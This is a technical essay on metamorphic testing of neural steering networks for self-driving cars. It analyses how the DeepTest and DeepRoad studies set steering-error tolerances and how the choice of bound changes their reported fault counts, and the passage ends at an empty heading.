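# Invariance, equivariance and tolerance in metamorphic tests of driving perception

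## What do metamorphic relations ask of a driving network?

Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the right output. The tester runs the program on an input and on an altered version of it, then checks whether the two outputs are related as a correct program's would be. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for ordinary programs such as database searches and shortest-path routines. Since about 2017, researchers have applied it to neural networks that steer cars. They add fog to a photograph of a road, or mirror the photograph, and compare the network's steering angles before and after the change.

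The comparison is meaningful only if the expected relation holds for good driving and the tester allows a suitable amount of deviation, both of which are harder to establish than they seem.

### The missing oracle

Every test needs a test oracle, which is a procedure for separating correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) survey the many ways of coping without a good one in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. An oracle for a sorting routine just checks whether the list is in order, but an oracle for a car is harder to write. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepTest*, which describes an early testing tool for steering networks, that a detailed specification would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. Even a photograph of a bend usually has no single correct steering angle, since a car can safely tolerate small variations.

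The standard data sets record the steering angle that a human driver chose, but that angle is a poor choice for the single correct answer in a test. It is what one person did on one occasion, and the same person would steer slightly differently the next time. It also exists only for roads and weather that somebody drove through, so there is no recorded angle for a sunny photograph onto which the tester has painted fog.

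Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Testers can often build a partial oracle, such as a metamorphic relation, which detects some errors but not others.

### From the sine function to the general form

Take a program that computes sines. It returns 0.9438 for the input 1.234. Few people could say offhand whether that is right, but anyone who remembers some trigonometry knows two facts about the sine function:

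sin(−x) = −sin(x)

sin(x + 2π) = sin(x)

So the tester runs the program again on −1.234 and expects −0.9438. If the program returns −0.9120 instead, the tester has found a fault without using a table of sines. Here 1.234 is the source input and −1.234 is the follow-up input. The metamorphic relation is the stated link between the input change and the required output.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, use these same two facts to introduce a general form:

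p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) for every input i

Here p is the function the program is supposed to compute, f_I is the change to the input, and f_O is the matching change to the output. In the first sine relation, both f_I and f_O flip the sign. In the second, f_I adds 2π and f_O leaves the output unchanged.

Here p is the ideal function, not the code. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field's first two decades, describes relations as necessary properties of the target function, so anything that computes the function correctly must satisfy them. A mathematician can prove such a property for sine, but for driving someone has to argue for it and may be wrong. If a correctly behaving car would break a relation, a test built on that relation will report good driving as faulty.

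The equation above also covers only some metamorphic relations. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) lists the belief that all relations are equalities as a common misconception. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) defines a relation more loosely, as a set R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n at least two. R contains the combinations of two or more inputs and their outputs that can occur if the function is correct. "The second output must be smaller than the first" fits this definition but not the equation, because no f_O gives the exact second value.

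### What the network computes

In most of this literature, the network takes a camera image as input and outputs a steering angle. The best-known example is NVIDIA's DAVE-2, released in 2016, which uses a single front-facing camera. Engineers train such a network on images paired with recorded driving actions, adjusting its weights until its outputs are close to the recorded actions. The network doesn't have to produce an intermediate statement that a tester could check, such as "there is a pedestrian on the right", so the tester works with the steering angle.

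Some of the networks need more than one image. Tian and colleagues tested three that had placed well in a public contest run by Udacity, an online education company. One of them, Rambo, uses the differences among three consecutive images, and another, Chauffeur, uses the previous 100. The source input for such networks is a stretch of video, so adding fog to only one frame simulates a flicker rather than weather. Liu, Luu and colleagues (2025) still used both networks in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving*. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested six networks that predict speed as well as steering.

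A steering angle can be either the road-wheel angle or the steering-wheel angle. The road-wheel angle is the angle between the front wheels and the car's heading. The steering-wheel angle is how far the driver has turned the steering wheel. In ordinary passenger cars it is around 15 times larger, because the steering gear reduces the motion. Tian and colleagues define steering as the front-wheel angle, with a maximum of 25 degrees to either side, and divide by 25 so that the network's output lies between −1 and 1. Liang and colleagues work in radians.

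The size of a steering tolerance depends on its unit, so the same number could allow a serious swerve or only a barely noticeable correction. For example, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a deviation at the front wheels of 2.5 degrees on the scaled output, 5.7 degrees in radians of road-wheel angle, and less than 0.4 degrees in radians of steering-wheel angle with a steering ratio of 15 to 1.

### Kinds of relation

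Here s(x) is the steering angle the network outputs on image x (left is positive); v(x) is the speed it outputs, if it outputs one; and T(x) is the altered image.

An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same:

s(T(x)) = s(x)

Adding fog to a driving image is the usual example. Fog doesn't change where the road bends, so the car should steer as it did without the fog. Zhang and colleagues use snow and heavy rain, and state that the relation holds for every image in the stream and every weather change in their set.

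An equivariance relation requires the output to change in a fixed, matching way:

s(T(x)) = g(s(x))

where the tester fixes g in advance. If T mirrors the image left to right, g flips the sign, and a bend that called for 4 degrees to the left now calls for 4 degrees to the right. Strictly speaking, invariance is the special case in which g does nothing. The separate name is still useful, because the two catch different faults. A network stuck at 4 degrees left whatever the camera shows would pass every invariance relation ever written, and fail the mirror test at once.

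A directional relation requires the output to move one way without giving its value:

v(T(x)) < v(x)

Liang and colleagues extract many relations of this sort from traffic rules with the help of language models, and write them in a fixed pattern: given that the car approaches an intersection, when the tester adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down. Taken literally, this is a very weak requirement, since a drop from 50 km/h to 49.9 satisfies it. One remedy is to require a minimum drop m, so that v(T(x)) ≤ v(x) − m. Liang and colleagues do something similar, with a bound they derive from the spread of predictions across the tested networks. Even with a minimum drop, slowing down may not be enough. In one of their red-light cases, the network slowed down, so the relation held, but the licensed drivers who reviewed it had expected the car to stop.

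Finally, almost nobody applies the exact equations to a steering network. Zhang and colleagues call strict equality "too strong to be practical", because a small change in steering may still leave the car in the safe zone. They accept any deviation up to an error bound ε, which turns the relation into

|s(T(x)) − g(s(x))| ≤ ε

The interval from −ε to ε is the tolerance band. Tian and colleagues note that a tight band produces false alarms, where the test reports a violation although the steering was acceptable, while a loose band makes the test miss faults. They derive their own bound from the network's average error on unaltered images.

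### One change, several demands

When a system has more than one output, the same input change may be expected to affect one output but not another, so whether a change should matter has to be decided separately for each output.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, assign invariance or equivariance to each output separately. Their example is an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. Shift a pedestrian 40 pixels to the right, and the box must move 40 pixels to the right. The label must stay "pedestrian" and the box must keep its size. The list of detected objects must also stay the same, with nothing lost and nothing new. So a single shift imposes one equivariance relation and three invariance relations. (All this is for a shift within the image.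 A pedestrian who steps closer to the camera should get a bigger box.)

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) includes relations for driving perception that ChatGPT proposed. Changing the brightness should leave the detected objects much as they were, while rotating the camera should change their orientation without making any disappear. Pasting a synthetic object into the scene should add that object to the list of detections.

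The table below does the same for driving, using three common input changes. Lane position means the car's sideways offset from the middle of its lane.

| Input change | Steering | Speed | Lane position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog added | unchanged | unchanged or lower (disputed) | unchanged |
| Image mirrored | changes sign (disputed) | unchanged | offset changes sign (disputed) |
| Pedestrian added ahead | changes or stays the same (disputed) | lower | shifts or stays the same (disputed) |

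Five of the nine cells are in dispute, and these are three of the simplest changes that anyone has thought of.

A careful driver slows down when fog or heavy rain reduces visibility, so a test should not expect speed to stay the same. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation under which the car should slow down when day changes to night. Liang and colleagues expect lower speed in snow, and their test flagged a network that kept its speed when they added some. The drivers who reviewed the case thought the conditions safe enough for a steady speed, but Liang and colleagues hold to the principle that snow calls for slowing down. Both positions seem defensible, which is a problem for a test that can only pass or fail the network.

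Mirroring a photograph taken in right-hand traffic produces a scene in left-hand traffic, so whether the steering should simply flip depends on what else is on the road.

Published relations differ on whether steering should change when a pedestrian is added. Liu and colleagues require the steering angle to change when an object appears in front of the car, to reduce the risk of collision. The relation in the co-evolutionary study requires steering to stay unchanged when the tester adds further actors. These relations need not contradict each other, because the road ahead may have been clear in the first scene, while the car in the second is already avoiding an obstacle. But a tester who copied either relation without its scene would be testing for the wrong behaviour about half the time. The correct change in speed is easier to specify. Liang and colleagues had a language model write relations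 that require the car to slow down for a pedestrian crossing ahead or walking close to the road edge, which is hard to object to.

A relation therefore needs a condition on its source inputs as well. Under one of the traffic-rule relations from the same work, the car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign is added. An expert reviewer strongly disagreed, because a car already travelling at 40 km/h doesn't need to slow down. The relation is a valid requirement only with the condition that the car is travelling faster than 50 km/h.

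### How far, and how close

Every relation of this sort needs two numbers, and people often run them together.

One is the transformation range: the strengths of input change over which the relation should hold. A little fog should not alter the steering, while fog so thick that the road disappears leaves no steering angle to preserve. The other is the tolerance band, which says how far the output may stray from the exact relation. If k is the strength of the change, the full requirement reads

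|s(T_k(x)) − g_k(s(x))| ≤ ε for every k from k_min to k_max

The range limits how the tester may change the image, and the band limits how the network may respond. Hu and colleagues include the range in every requirement, along with the transformation and which outputs should stay the same or change, but they don't list a tolerance separately. This omission matters little for class labels, which either match or don't, but a test of steering angles needs a tolerance because the angle is continuous.

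Rotation shows why the range of a transformation and the tolerance band need separate treatment. Tian and colleagues rotated images by 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3. A small rotation imitates a slightly tilted camera, and the steering should hardly change. At 30 degrees, they note, the correct output is no longer easy to define without knowing what the image contains. A tester who gets many violations at 30 degrees should narrow the range of rotations rather than widen the band, because a wider band would also apply at 3 degrees, where the relation is sound and violations are probably real. A natural outer limit for the range is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. There is little point in testing for stable steering in a blizzard if the maker does not allow the car to drive in one.

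Widening the tolerance is sometimes the right change, but it can let real faults pass. Adigun and colleagues flew pairs of simulated drones between platforms 100 metres apart, then had them fly the same routes in reverse. Distances had to agree within 1 metre and flight times within 3 seconds. One run broke the relation by taking about 7 seconds longer, because a drone was slow to register that it had arrived. They attributed the delay to overload, widened the time tolerance to 10 seconds, and saw no further failures. At the usual speed of 1 metre per second, the flight takes around 100 seconds, so the test now accepts a discrepancy of about a tenth of the flight time, even if a fault in the navigation code causes it.

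### Recorded images and moving cars

In an offline test, the tester feeds recorded images to the network and scores its predictions, which don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the predictions steer a car, usually a simulated one, and so affect what the camera captures next.

A deviation can matter more or less in a moving car than in an offline test. Suppose the network outputs a wildly wrong steering angle on one foggy frame and sensible angles on the frames around it. Offline, this is a clear violation, but in a moving car the wheels may barely have begun to turn before the next command corrects them. Now suppose the network is off by half a degree in the same direction on every foggy frame. Each error is well within most tolerance bands, but in a closed loop the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, and the camera images then come from a position that the training data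 may hardly cover.

In closed-loop testing, once the sunny and foggy runs diverge, frame 200 of one no longer shows the same place as frame 200 of the other, so comparing angles frame by frame stops making sense. The tester has to compare whole journeys by distance covered, time taken or the largest offset from the lane centre, much as with the drones.

Offline tests need far fewer resources, and they use real photographs. Liang and colleagues work offline and list the lack of full-system simulation as a limitation, but they defend the choice by arguing that the industry relies heavily on data collected on real roads. The defence is reasonable, but an offline violation only tells us about the network's prediction, and we need a further argument to conclude where the car would have gone.

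### What a pass shows

Suppose the network passes. The two outputs are consistent with each other, and both may be wrong.

A program can satisfy metamorphic relations and still be wrong. One that computes sin(3x) instead of sin(x) satisfies both sine relations for every input. Similarly, a steering network that outputs zero on every image passes the fog and mirror relations even with the tolerance set to zero, because its output doesn't change in fog and zero with its sign flipped is still zero. Yet it would leave the road at the first bend. More realistic networks can also pass while making errors. If a network responds to a seam of tar as though it were a lane marking, it may well do so in light fog too, and so pass the fog relation.

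A failed test is more informative than a passed one. If an exact relation really is necessary, a violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though not which one. *Metamorphic testing* (Segura, Towey and colleagues, 2018) presents this as the method's attraction, because a tester can learn that a program is faulty without being able to tell whether any particular output is correct.

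The tolerance band, ε, weakens even that. Suppose the ideal angle is 5 degrees and anything within 1 degree of it is acceptable. Outputs of 4 and 6 degrees are then both acceptable, but they differ by 2 degrees, so a narrower band raises a false alarm. Outputs of 8 and 8.5 degrees are both unacceptable, but they differ by only half a degree, so a band at least that wide misses the error. No value of ε handles both cases correctly, because ε limits the difference between the outputs, while acceptability depends on how far each output is from the ideal angle, which is unknown. Hu and colleagues note that testing can find counterexamples to a requirement, but showing that the requirement holds would take formal verification.

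## How did DeepTest decide how much steering may change?

DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues described in 2017, lets the steering err by a multiple of the network's own usual error instead of setting a tolerance in degrees. The tester chooses the multiple. DeepRoad, published in 2018, uses a fixed bound. With DeepTest's rule, Tian and colleagues reported thousands of faults in three networks that had done well in Udacity's contest, but the number depends heavily on the multiple.

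### From equal angles to a multiple of the error

Tian and colleagues started from the strict invariance relation and gave it up as too tight, which left them needing a size for the deviation they would allow. They found one in the networks themselves. Even on ordinary images, a network's output differs a little from the angle the human driver chose. Write θ̂_i for the human's angle on image i, and θ_oi for the network's output on the same unaltered image. The mean squared error over n images is

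MSE_orig = (1/n) Σ (θ̂_i − θ_oi)²

and the relaxed relation for the altered image, with output θ_ti, is

(θ̂_i − θ_ti)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig

where λ is a number that the tester picks.

Suppose the human steered 0.10 on the scale from −1 to 1, the network outputs 0.50 on the foggy version, and MSE_orig is 0.05. If the full scale stands for 25 degrees at the front wheels, the network is steering 10 degrees further left than the human did. The squared error is 0.16. At λ = 5 the limit is 0.25, so the network passes. At λ = 3 the limit is 0.15, so DeepTest reports a fault. Raising λ reduces false alarms but increases missed faults.

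Taking the square root shows that the output may differ from the human's angle by up to √λ times the root-mean-square error. At λ = 5 that limit is about 2.2 times the network's typical error, and raising λ from 1 to 10 widens the band only by a factor of 3.2. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 32% of unaltered images would break the relation at λ = 1, 2.5% at λ = 5 and 0.16% at λ = 10. The article doesn't report the actual shares for the three networks, which would be a useful baseline because a foggy image's failure means little if its sunny original fails too.

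### Three networks and seven simple changes

The networks were Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had placed second, third and sixth in the contest. Tian and colleagues chose them because all three ran on Keras, the software library that DeepTest supported. They trained Epoch themselves because its weights were not public.

DeepTest took 1,000 images and applied seven simple changes to each: shifting, enlarging, shearing, rotating, blurring, raising the contrast, and raising the brightness. Each change had ten versions, most of them graded by strength, such as shifts of 10 to 100 pixels. This produced 70,000 altered images. Fog and rain were added separately with Adobe Photoshop filters. Finally, a guided search combined the simple changes and kept any image that raised neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons that at least one test image activates.

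The article describes the 1,000 images as randomly chosen, but in the code that Tian and colleagues released, the script for Chauffeur takes 1,000 consecutive frames from a single recording. Using consecutive frames makes sense because Chauffeur needs a stretch of video, and the script alters a run-up of 100 frames in the same way. But neighbouring frames look almost alike, so if the network misreads one bend, it may do so in forty frames, and DeepTest will count these as forty faults.

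### What λ does to the counts

These are the reports for all three networks together, at four of the article's ten values of λ. The counts for simple changes also depend on a second setting, ε, which is 0.03 here.

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

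For the same networks and images, the total ranges from 3,461 to 45,948 reports across the grid of settings. Tian and colleagues give λ = 5 and ε = 0.03 as an example, but don't argue for that choice. These settings produce 6,339 reports.

Roughly tripling the width of the band removes 99% of the rain reports, so most of those errors were modest, and whether they count as faults depends on the tolerance. Nearly a third of the fog reports survive the same widening, largely because of one network, Rambo. At λ = 5, Rambo accounts for 4,112 of the 4,448 fog reports, and those 4,112 are about two thirds of everything DeepTest reported at that setting. Rambo works from the differences between consecutive frames, and fog reduces those differences, which may be why it did so badly. Unlike the rain finding, the finding about Rambo in fog doesn't need a carefully justified tolerance, because the errors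 were serious under any plausible λ.

The article's text gives 4,448 reports for rain and 741 for fog, but its table gives the reverse. The table is right, because the separate breakdown by network lists 650, 64 and 27 reports for rain, which add up to 741.

The other slip is in the column for simple changes at ε = 0.05, where the count is 3,376 at λ = 3, 4,884 at λ = 4 and 641 at λ = 5. The rise at λ = 4 is impossible because raising λ can only remove reports. The fog entry in the same row is also 4,884, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong cell. The true value must lie between 1,064, the entry in the same row for the stricter ε = 0.04, and 3,376, the entry for λ = 3.

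### A comparison with the human driver

The relaxed relation compares the network's output on the altered image with the human's angle, not with the network's output on the original image, which affects the result only through the average. This differs from the metamorphic relations in the previous section and changes which behaviour fails the test.

With the human's angle still at 0.10, MSE_orig at 0.05 and λ at 5, the output may differ from the human's angle by up to 0.5. If the network outputs −0.35 on the sunny image and 0.55 on the foggy one, fog has changed the steering by 0.90, or 22.5 degrees on the 25-degree scale, from a right turn to a left turn. The network still passes because each output is only 0.45 from the human's angle. If it instead outputs 0.70 on both images, fog has not changed the steering, but DeepTest reports a fault under fog because the error is 0.60.

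The only part of the metamorphic idea that remains is the assumption that the angle the human chose on the clear road is still right when fog covers the road. DeepTest uses that angle as the label for the altered image and then scores the network in the ordinary way. It therefore has the same drawbacks as any test that treats a recorded angle as the correct answer.

There is a decent case for comparing the model's steering with a human's angle, because this catches some consistent errors that comparing only the model's outputs would miss. The contest data already included the human angles, so the test needed no extra labelling. A developer who learns that the car steers 15 degrees off in fog will also want to fix it, even if the car is equally far off in sunshine.

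Scaling by MSE_orig reduces that advantage, though. If a network outputs zero on every image, its errors are the human's steering angles, so its MSE_orig is the average of their squares. At λ = 5, it fails only where the squared angle exceeds five times that average. This can happen on at most a fifth of the images used to compute the average, because otherwise those images alone would push the average above its own value. By the same arithmetic, any network whose output doesn't change with the fog passes on at least four fifths of those images, however badly it drives.

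### A worse network gets a wider band

If one network has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.05 and another has 0.10, then at λ = 5 the first may stray 0.11 from the human's angle and the second 0.22. If both miss that angle by 0.16 (4 degrees on the 25-degree scale) on the same foggy bend, DeepTest reports an error in the more accurate network and passes the other, even though the lane is equally wide for both.

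This also makes comparisons between networks unreliable. Tian and colleagues found 650 faults in rain for Chauffeur and only 64 for Epoch, and remarked that some models are more prone to certain errors than others. But they list an error of 0.10 for Epoch and 0.06 for Chauffeur, so DeepTest's tolerance was looser for Epoch. Some of the tenfold gap may reflect a real difference between the networks, but we can't tell how much from the counts alone.

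The band is also set by a single average over every kind of road. Suppose a network is off by 0.05 on 990 images and by 0.70 on ten images of sharp bends. Those ten images nearly triple the mean squared error, from 0.0025 to 0.0074, and widen the band at λ = 5 from 2.8 to 4.8 degrees. The wider band also applies to straight roads, where the network was accurate and a 4-degree error is hard to excuse.

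Scaling the tolerance by the network's usual error lets DeepTest check whether altered images, such as those with added fog, make the network much less accurate than it usually is. With a fixed bound, a mediocre network would produce thousands of reports of inaccuracy that the developer already knew about from the contest score. Scaling by error also requires no outside standard, and in 2017 none was available for a network that outputs only a steering angle.

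For picking out images to retrain on, that is good enough. It is a poor basis for saying that a car steers acceptably.

### The second filter

Tian and colleagues added a filter for changes such as large rotations, where the human's angle may no longer apply. For each simple change at each strength, they computed the network's mean squared error over all the altered images, still against the original human angles, and kept the change only if

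|MSE_trans − MSE_orig| ≤ ε

(This ε limits a difference between two averages. It is not the tolerance band on a single steering angle, for which the previous section used the same letter.)

The filter treats a broad jump in error, such as when the images are rotated by 30 degrees, as a sign that the labels are probably no longer right. The same jump could occur if the labels were still right and the network handled rotated images very badly, and the filter can't distinguish the two cases. It discards the changes on which a network fails broadly and keeps only occasional failures on changes that the network mostly handles well.

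That makes some of the published results hard to interpret. The breakdown by network shows 23 faults for Rambo under shearing and none for the other two, which Tian and colleagues take as a difference between the networks. The absence of faults for Chauffeur could mean that it handles sheared images well, or that it handles them so badly that the filter removed those images.

The way the scripts process images may also explain the results for enlarged images. The script that Tian and colleagues released for Chauffeur enlarges the image by a factor of 1.5 to 6, then shrinks it to 320 by 240 pixels before the network receives it, which undoes almost the whole change. Chauffeur has no faults under enlargement. The script for Epoch cuts off the top 200 rows of pixels before it resizes the image, so the enlargement does alter the view, and Epoch is the only network with faults under enlargement.

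DeepTest exempts rain and fog from the filter on the grounds that they should leave the steering unchanged. In a later experiment in the same article, Epoch's listed error was 0.10 on original images and 0.18 on foggy ones. Taken at face value, that gap of 0.08 is larger than any ε in the table, so without the exemption, the filter would have removed fog from Epoch's results altogether. The exemption keeps the test from excluding fog when fog causes large errors, which are what the test is meant to find.

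But the same reasoning should cover blur, brightness and contrast. Like fog, they don't move the road, yet they go through the filter. It would be better to separate changes that move things in the image from changes that don't.

The images from the guided search are also exempt, for a weaker reason. Each may combine several changes, so there is no single change to filter out, but that doesn't make the labels right. The released search script for Chauffeur draws rotations of up to 30 degrees, for which the human's steering angle may well be wrong. The search produced 1,339 images across the three networks. If those are the images behind the 820 reports at λ = 5, about 61% of them failed, and an unknown share of those failures are due to labels that no longer fit.

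Later studies re-examined the neuron coverage that guides this search. The original evidence for it was mixed, since coverage correlated strongly with the steering angle in Epoch (0.78) but weakly and negatively in Chauffeur and Rambo (−0.10 and −0.11). Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) built 2,095 test suites, some on the Udacity driving data, to examine how coverage trades off against finding defects and keeping the inputs natural. Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021), in *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, applied realistic image changes to a driving network and studied the effect on its output and its coverage. Both studies bear on which images a tester should generate, but even with a better search, the tester would still have to choose λ to set how far the steering may deviate.

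### Who decided what was a false alarm?

Tian and colleagues checked the 6,339 reports by hand, looking at the images and asking whether the network's steering was in fact safe. They judged 130 reports (2%) to be false alarms. They call the procedure subjective and approximate, and add that they all reviewed the images and agreed on the false alarms.

That is a small group judging the output of its own tool, with no stated criterion for "safe" and no outside raters. Asking people directly makes sense, since the band is supposed to approximate safe steering, and going through thousands of images is more than many authors would do. But it is hard to tell from a still image whether a few degrees of extra steering would have mattered, because that depends on the speed and on what the network does over the next second.

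The 2% is also an average over very unequal groups:

| Source of the reports | Reports at λ = 5 | Judged false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Guided search | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |

Rambo's thousands of failures in fog lower the overall share, which is 4.6% without them. The simple changes have the highest share even though they are the only group that went through the filter. Both false alarms that the article illustrates come from changes that move the road in the image, one a 50-pixel shift and the other a shear. In such cases a different steering angle may well have been correct.

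The audit covers only one setting and measures only false alarms, although λ is supposed to balance false alarms against missed faults. Tian and colleagues did not review the further 5,392 rain reports that appear when λ drops from 5 to 1, so it is unknown how many of them were real faults that λ = 5 misses. They also did not check a sample of the images that passed.

### Is 0.06 a mean squared error?

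The article lists "MSE" values of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch, but these are probably root-mean-square errors. Udacity ranked the contest entries by root-mean-square error, and the winner scored about 0.05. Chauffeur came third. If its mean squared error were 0.06, its root-mean-square error would be 0.24, almost five times the winner's, which is hardly possible for third place. In addition, the scripts that Tian and colleagues released for measuring the three networks' accuracy take the square root of the mean squared error and print the result under the name "mse".

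So the listed values are very likely mislabeled root-mean-square errors. It is less clear whether the tests squared them before using them in the relation, because the released files lack the metamorphic test folder that the code's instructions mention. If the tests used 0.06 unsquared, the band at λ = 5 is √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or 13.7 degrees on the 25-degree scale. If they squared it first, as the equation requires, the band is √5 × 0.06 = 0.13, or 3.4 degrees.

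On the wide reading, the test becomes very lax. Epoch's 0.10 would give it a band of 25 degrees at λ = 10, so Epoch could turn the wheels as far as they go on a straight road and still pass. The narrow reading also changes the result of the case worked through earlier. Rambo's 0.05 would correspond to a mean squared error of 0.0025, and an output of 0.50 against a human's 0.10 would fail at every λ below 64.

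The same ambiguity affects the filter. If Epoch's 0.18 in fog and 0.10 on clear images are root-mean-square errors, the mean squared errors are 0.032 and 0.010. The gap between them is 0.022, so fog would have passed the filter at ε = 0.03 after all. Retraining Epoch on rainy and foggy images cut its listed error in rain from 0.13 to 0.07, which Tian and colleagues report as an improvement of up to 46%. If those figures are also root-mean-square errors, the mean squared error fell by 71%.

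The unit is uncertain too. The article defines steering as the road-wheel angle divided by 25 degrees. But the released script that prepares one of the test recordings reads a field called "steering_wheel_angle" and stores the value unchanged, with no division. Heyse and Bouton (2016), in *End-to-end Driving Controls Predictions from Images*, a student project on the same Udacity challenge, likewise trained their networks to output the steering-wheel angle. If the values are radians at the steering wheel, and the steering ratio is 15 to 1, the band at the front wheels is much narrower on either reading:

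| Band at λ = 5 for a listed value of 0.06 | Scale of 25 degrees at the front wheels | Radians at the steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 is a mean squared error | 13.7° | 2.1° |
| 0.06 is a root-mean-square error | 3.4° | 0.5° |

The largest of these is about 27 times the smallest. At 13.7 degrees, the test would accept steering that takes a car out of its lane almost at once at motorway speed, while at half a degree it might flag corrections too small for a passenger to notice. A tester reusing λ = 5 should therefore recompute MSE_orig from the network's own outputs, in a known unit, and convert the band into an angle at the front wheels. Whether an error of that size is acceptable then depends on the car's speed and the width of its lane.

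## What happens to the results when the steering bound is moved?

DeepRoad's bound is the same fixed number of degrees for every network. Zhang and colleagues reported failure counts at four bounds, from 10 to 40 degrees, so readers can check which conclusions depend on the choice. The three networks rank in the same order at every bound, but the gap between two of them in rain grows from almost nothing to 71 failures against none.

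### A fixed bound

DeepRoad's strict relation is DNN(τ(i)) = DNN(i), where DNN is the network's steering angle, i a recorded image and τ a weather change. Since strict equality is impractical, Zhang and colleagues count the images on which the two outputs differ by more than an error bound ε:

IB(ε) = number of images i with |DNN(i) − DNN(τ(i))| > ε

IB is short for inconsistent behaviours. Unlike DeepTest's rule, this count uses neither the human driver's angle nor the network's usual error.

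DeepRoad trained an image generator called UNIT on sunny driving frames and YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to make the follow-up images by redrawing the sunny frames in the new weather. DeepRoad tested Autumn, Rwightman and Chauffeur, three networks from the Udacity contest. DeepTest had also tested Chauffeur.

| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
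|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

In snow, Chauffeur has far more violations than Rwightman at every bound, and the ratio grows from 14 at 10° to 47 at 40°. In rain, Chauffeur has 1.1 times as many violations as Rwightman at 10° and about 4 times as many at 30°. A tester who published only the 10° results would call the two models about equally stable in rain, while one who published only the 40° results would report no rain violations for Rwightman.

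### What lies between the columns

Each row of the table is a few points on a curve of violations against the bound. The drop from one point to the next is the number of images whose deviation lies between those two bounds, so subtracting neighbouring columns shows how large the deviations were. For rain:

| Deviation | Autumn | Chauffeur | Rwightman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° to 20° | 0 | 535 | 564 |
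| 20° to 30° | 0 | 81 | 69 |
| 30° to 40° | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Over 40° | 5,279 | 71 | 0 |

Chauffeur and Rwightman are nearly the same up to 40°. Almost all of the difference between them comes from 71 images on which Chauffeur's steering moved by more than 40°. The ratio in the first table grows because those 71 are divided by smaller and smaller numbers.

That is far more useful to a developer than any one count. Finding that Chauffeur is four times worse in rain suggests a general weakness and perhaps a need for more rainy training data, whereas finding that it behaves like Rwightman except on 71 images suggests looking at those images. They may even come from a single event. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (Valiente, Zaman and colleagues, 2019) gives the recording rate of the Udacity cameras as about 20 images a second, so 71 consecutive frames would cover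 about three and a half seconds of driving.

The curve also shows where a ranking could change with the bound. In rain, Rwightman has slightly more deviations than Chauffeur between 10° and 20°. If that continues below 10°, the two curves soon cross, and Rwightman would rank as the worse network at a bound of 5°. The snow results show no sign of such a reversal.

### A count that never moves

Autumn has 5,279 violations in rain at every bound, so no rainy image changed its steering by between 10° and 40°, the range that contains nearly all of the other networks' violations. The pattern in snow is similar but less extreme, since 88% of Autumn's violations at 10° remain at 40°.

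If rain made the network's predictions somewhat less accurate, the deviations should vary widely in size. A gap 30 degrees wide looks more like an output that jumps to a distant value and stays there, or a mistake in how the test prepared Autumn's images. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish these causes, because the columns end before Autumn's count begins to fall. Raising the bound until the count reached zero would help distinguish them. If all 5,279 violations disappeared within a few degrees of each other, a stuck output would be the likely cause.

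Zhang and colleagues suggest a different reason, that Autumn looks at images without using any history. But by their own description, Autumn steers by optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved since an earlier frame. This uses a little history, and it may be the source of Autumn's errors. UNIT redraws frames one at a time, so smears and droplets could jump about between frames, and optical flow would register the jumps as motion. This is only a suspicion, but it fits DeepTest's worst result, Rambo's in fog, because Rambo also steers by changes between images, which frame-by-frame editing is likely to distort.

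The finding about Autumn therefore hardly depends on the steering bound, but it may still be weak evidence of how Autumn would drive in real rain.

### Out of how many images?

Zhang and colleagues never state how many frames their violation counts are out of. They list two sunny test recordings, one of 15,212 frames and one of 5,614. The smaller is evidently Udacity's standard test set, for which *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks* (2018) gives the same figure. The total for snow can't be 5,614, because the Autumn model alone has 11,635 violations there.

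The snowy images may have come from the long recording and the rainy ones from the short one. Autumn would then fail on 76% of the snowy images and 94% of the rainy ones, and a 94% failure rate would fit the idea that something broke outright. Or both recordings may have been used for both kinds of weather, 20,826 frames in all, which would give failure rates of 56% in snow and 25% in rain. So it is unclear which weather had the higher failure rate for Autumn. Comparisons between networks within one kind of weather are safer, assuming all three received the same images.

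At 20 images a second, the short recording lasts under five minutes and the long one under thirteen. The "thousands of inconsistent behaviors" mentioned in the abstract therefore come from at most about seventeen minutes of driving.

### Degrees at which wheel?

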